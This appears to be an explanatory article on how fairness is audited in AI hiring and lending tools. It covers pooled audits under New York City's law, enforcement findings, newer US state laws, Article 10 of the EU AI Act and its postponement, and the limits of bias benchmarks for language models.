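| It has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
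| It has used the tool but has too little data | Historical data pooled with other employers', including its own, or test data |
| It has enough data of its own | Its own historical data, or pooled data that include its own |

An employer with three years of data can choose an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it gives the auditor its own records. The rule sets no minimum for the employer's share of the pool. According to the department's guidance, the other employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of job. Employers may also limit the data to a region or a period, though the audit should explain why.

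The department's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. Whether an employer may use test data depends on how much data a "statistically significant" audit needs, which the department has not defined and leaves to the auditor.

### A pooled audit that passes

Suppose two employers use the same screening software, which rates applicants' qualifications as low, middle or high and advances everyone rated middle or high. At the first employer, 40 per cent of the applicants in each group are rated low, 20 per cent middle and 40 per cent high. At the second, group A has the same mix, but group B has 70 per cent low, 10 per cent middle and 20 per cent high.

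| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 540 of 900 | 540 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Second employer | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 | 570 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

The second employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, although its own applicants from group B are half as likely to advance as those from group A. The software applies the same rule to everyone, so the difference comes entirely from who applies. The 30-point gap is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 13 points. The pooled ratio would stay above 0.8 until the second employer supplied more than 40 per cent of group B's applicants.

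Pooling can also produce a failure that no employer has, just as combining the lender's two regions created a gap that existed in neither.

Pooling data across employers can help because a small employer may have only a handful of applicants in some categories, which would make its own ratios mostly noise. Even in the city's larger illustration, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. An auditor could reduce the noise without hiding the employer's own result by publishing both the pooled ratios and the employer's, with margins of error, but the rule does not require this.

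### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. For the other 9 per cent, they could not tell which kind was used.

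When a report used historical data, Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. In 62 per cent of the audits, they could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool. Some employers' reports contained identical results. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, share some underlying analyses. That would be legal if the employers had met the conditions for pooling data, but a job applicant who reads one of these audits learns little about that employer's own applicants.

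The test data were sometimes worse. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If the function drew every group's scores from the same range, the impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample, however the tool treated real people. In another case, every group in the test data had the same selection rate.

An annual audit should at least reflect changes in the applicant pool. But Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so they would not show any later change in applicants.

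Just over half of the audits (53 per cent) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for race or for race and sex combined. Each audit contains many ratios, so most of them could still be higher. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 reports in which 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Neither figure can be used to work out how often individual employers would pass if tested on their own applicants, because the data are pooled across employers.

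### Cut-offs that nobody uses

For tools that give scores, the audit also compares what share of each group scores above the median, though few employers interview exactly the upper half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and group B's mean is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Then 54 per cent of group A and 46 per cent of group B score above the common median, and the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer instead sets a cutoff for interviews that 10 per cent of group A passes, 6.9 per cent of group B passes it and the ratio falls to 0.69.

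The median also depends on whose scores are pooled. A score above the median for applicants across all the vendor's customers may be below it for one employer's applicants, so the same person can count as a success in one audit and a failure in another. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and explain how employers set their cut-offs.

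### Applicants missing from the count

Auditors must report how many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, but must leave them out of the ratios. The department forbids auditors to infer the missing information. This avoids the errors that arise when the lender guesses group membership from records, but it means the audit covers only people who chose to answer. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83 per cent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

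They calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing, and all of them might belong to one group, then

selected / (applied + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

where "selected" and "applied" count the group's known members. In the city's example, 250 people are missing. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 to 66 per cent, and the impact ratio, with white applicants' rate held fixed, from 0.51 to 1.27, instead of 0.84.

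With this method, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the published ratios. The method assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Both figures show what is possible given the missing data and are not estimates of how many tools fail.

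### Enforcement and newer state laws

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

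Stricter enforcement should make audits more complete and more common, but it would not change which applicants an audit may include, so the second employer in the example would still pass.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two newer state laws that take different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect. This standard concerns the people the employer assessed, so a good result on another employer's applicants should be a weak defence. But Illinois does not require employers to measure the effect in advance. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants about such tools, but not to audit the tools. In a discrimination case, a court may consider evidence of testing for bias, and it could then ask whom the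 test covered.

### Representative data in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to stating the requirement that New York's rule lacks. Article 10 covers the data that providers, the companies that develop AI systems, use to train and test "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit assessment. Under the current wording, given in Osborne Clarke's annotated version of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. They must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of that use, as far as the purpose requires.

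In terms of covariate shift, this requires an evaluation population whose inputs resemble those of the deployment population. A provider that tested a lending model only in the first region and sold it for use in the second would have trouble meeting this requirement.

How much protection Article 10 gives will depend on how regulators read "representative" and "intended purpose". If "representative" only means that each group makes up the right share of the test data, the data could still contain group B's old mix of records, and the provider would miss the gap in the new region. The provider also defines the intended purpose. If that purpose is lending anywhere in the EU, data that represent the EU as a whole might satisfy the article and still be unrepresentative of each country, just as Ding and colleagues' income model could meet parity across the United States and violate it in individual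 states. Article 10 sets no numerical test of representativeness and names no fairness measure.

Companies that use a system ("deployers" in the act) must monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The article on deployers' duties does not require them to calculate a fairness gap among the people they serve.

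### A later start

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment and credit assessment according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

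Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Covariate shift alone would not end this exemption, because a change in who applies for loans is not a change in the model's design. An old lending model could therefore be used on a very different population without ever coming under Article 10.

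The amendment also makes it easier to measure fairness in the population a system serves. To compare ethnic groups, a company needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected data. The original act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so a lender could use it to test for bias among its own applicants. The article places no new obligation on anyone to do so. The processing must be strictly necessary, and no other party may receive or access the data. This last condition seems to rule out testing for ethnic bias through pooled audits like New York's, in which several employers send individual records to one auditor.

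### Bias benchmarks for language models

Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce text in response to a prompt. Developers commonly test these models for bias with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that they can give to any model. Many benchmarks use pairs of prompts that differ only in a word that indicates a person's group, such as a name or pronoun, and measure how much the responses differ.

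As long as the developer does not change the model, the probability of each response to a given prompt is fixed. What differs between the benchmark and real use is the mix of prompts. The measured gap is an average over that mix, just as a selection rate is an average over a group's inputs. Suppose two models are tested on quiz questions, such as whether "he" or "she" is more likely to be a nurse, but 95 per cent of users' prompts are practical requests:

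| | Gap on quiz questions | Gap on practical requests | Benchmark result | Average gap in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A developer who chose the model with the better benchmark result would get the one with the larger fairness gap in use. Each model behaves the same way on the benchmark and in use when given the same prompt. If the benchmark contains no practical requests, reweighting its results cannot correct them, because there are no results for practical requests to give more weight to.

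Paired-prompt tests hold the request fixed and change only the user's group, like the experiments that sent employers matching résumés under different names. They therefore miss differences that arise when groups ask for different things. If one group asks more often for help with a task that the model does badly, its members can get worse help on average even if the model responds to identical requests equally well for every group.

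The comparison with lending fails when there is no true label. A loan applicant either would or would not repay, but no gender is correct for the doctor in a bedtime story. Without a true label, P(Y|X), true positive rates and calibration are undefined. An auditor can still compare how often something happens in the responses for each group, which resembles demographic parity, but must decide which differences are harmful. Some benchmarks do have right answers. For example, a question may give too little information to tell which of two people committed a crime, and the correct response is to say so. In a conversation, what a user types next depends on what the model wrote before, so the model influences its own distribution of inputs.

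### Tests with more realistic prompts

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether ordinary benchmarks predict gender and occupation bias in more realistic tasks, using seven language models. From earlier benchmarks they adapted measures of whether a model avoids assuming a gender, leans towards one gender overall, and follows stereotypes about occupations. They then applied similar measures to longer texts that people might request: children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for learners of English.

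The standard measures had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. The model that the benchmark rated least biased was also the least biased in realistic use no more often than expected by chance. With only seven models, though, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The study is good evidence against relying on the benchmark to choose a model, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of test are unrelated.

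Earlier experiments had suggested that a short instruction not to discriminate could remove a model's bias in judging résumés. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to the prompt that a real employer might include: the company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10 per cent of candidates. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones.

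With these details, the instructions against bias stopped working reliably. Interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Models could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as their college, without showing this in their written reasoning.

A gap of 12 points is more likely to break the 80 per cent rule when the employer is more selective. Selection rates of 60 and 48 per cent give an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, while rates of 24 and 12 per cent give 0.5. So an employer that uses such a model to select a small share of its applicants has more reason to test the model with the employer's own instructions.

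The experiment kept the résumés comparable and changed the text around them, so it shows how a model's decisions depend on surrounding text that simple tests leave out. In terms of covariate shift, a test with bare résumés covers inputs that employers may never use. Karvonen and Marks also found a remedy that carried over better than the instructions did. They used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised those directions. This usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5.

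Developers have since replaced these models, so the size and direction of the gaps may now be different. The prompts were realistic, but researchers chose the companies and wrote the scenarios, so an actual employer's applicants and instructions could produce a larger gap, a smaller one or one in the opposite direction.

### Private conversations and common yardsticks

Developers have two good reasons to keep using standard benchmarks. Real conversations are private and can contain medical, financial or family details, so developers cannot publish them as a test set. Companies also need to use the same prompts to compare their models, but each company's users ask for different things.

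The second reason is sound only if models rank similarly on the benchmark and in use, and Lum and colleagues did not find this for gender and occupation. Even without this similarity, a developer can use a benchmark to check whether an update has made a particular behaviour worse, since both versions receive the same prompts.

Privacy limits what a developer can publish more than what it can measure. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, examines whether ChatGPT's responses vary with the user's name. A language model compared the responses, which let the researchers use private chats without people reading them. Outsiders cannot check such results against the conversations, so they have to trust the company or an auditor with access.

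A company could help outsiders check its system by publishing how often its users make each kind of request and how large the gap between groups is for each kind. An employer or a regulator could then weight the gaps by its own mix of requests, just as a lender can recalculate an error rate from the rates for each kind of record. The categories would have to be narrow enough that the gap is roughly constant within each one. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that "judging a résumé" is too broad a category, because the gap depended on what else the prompt contained.
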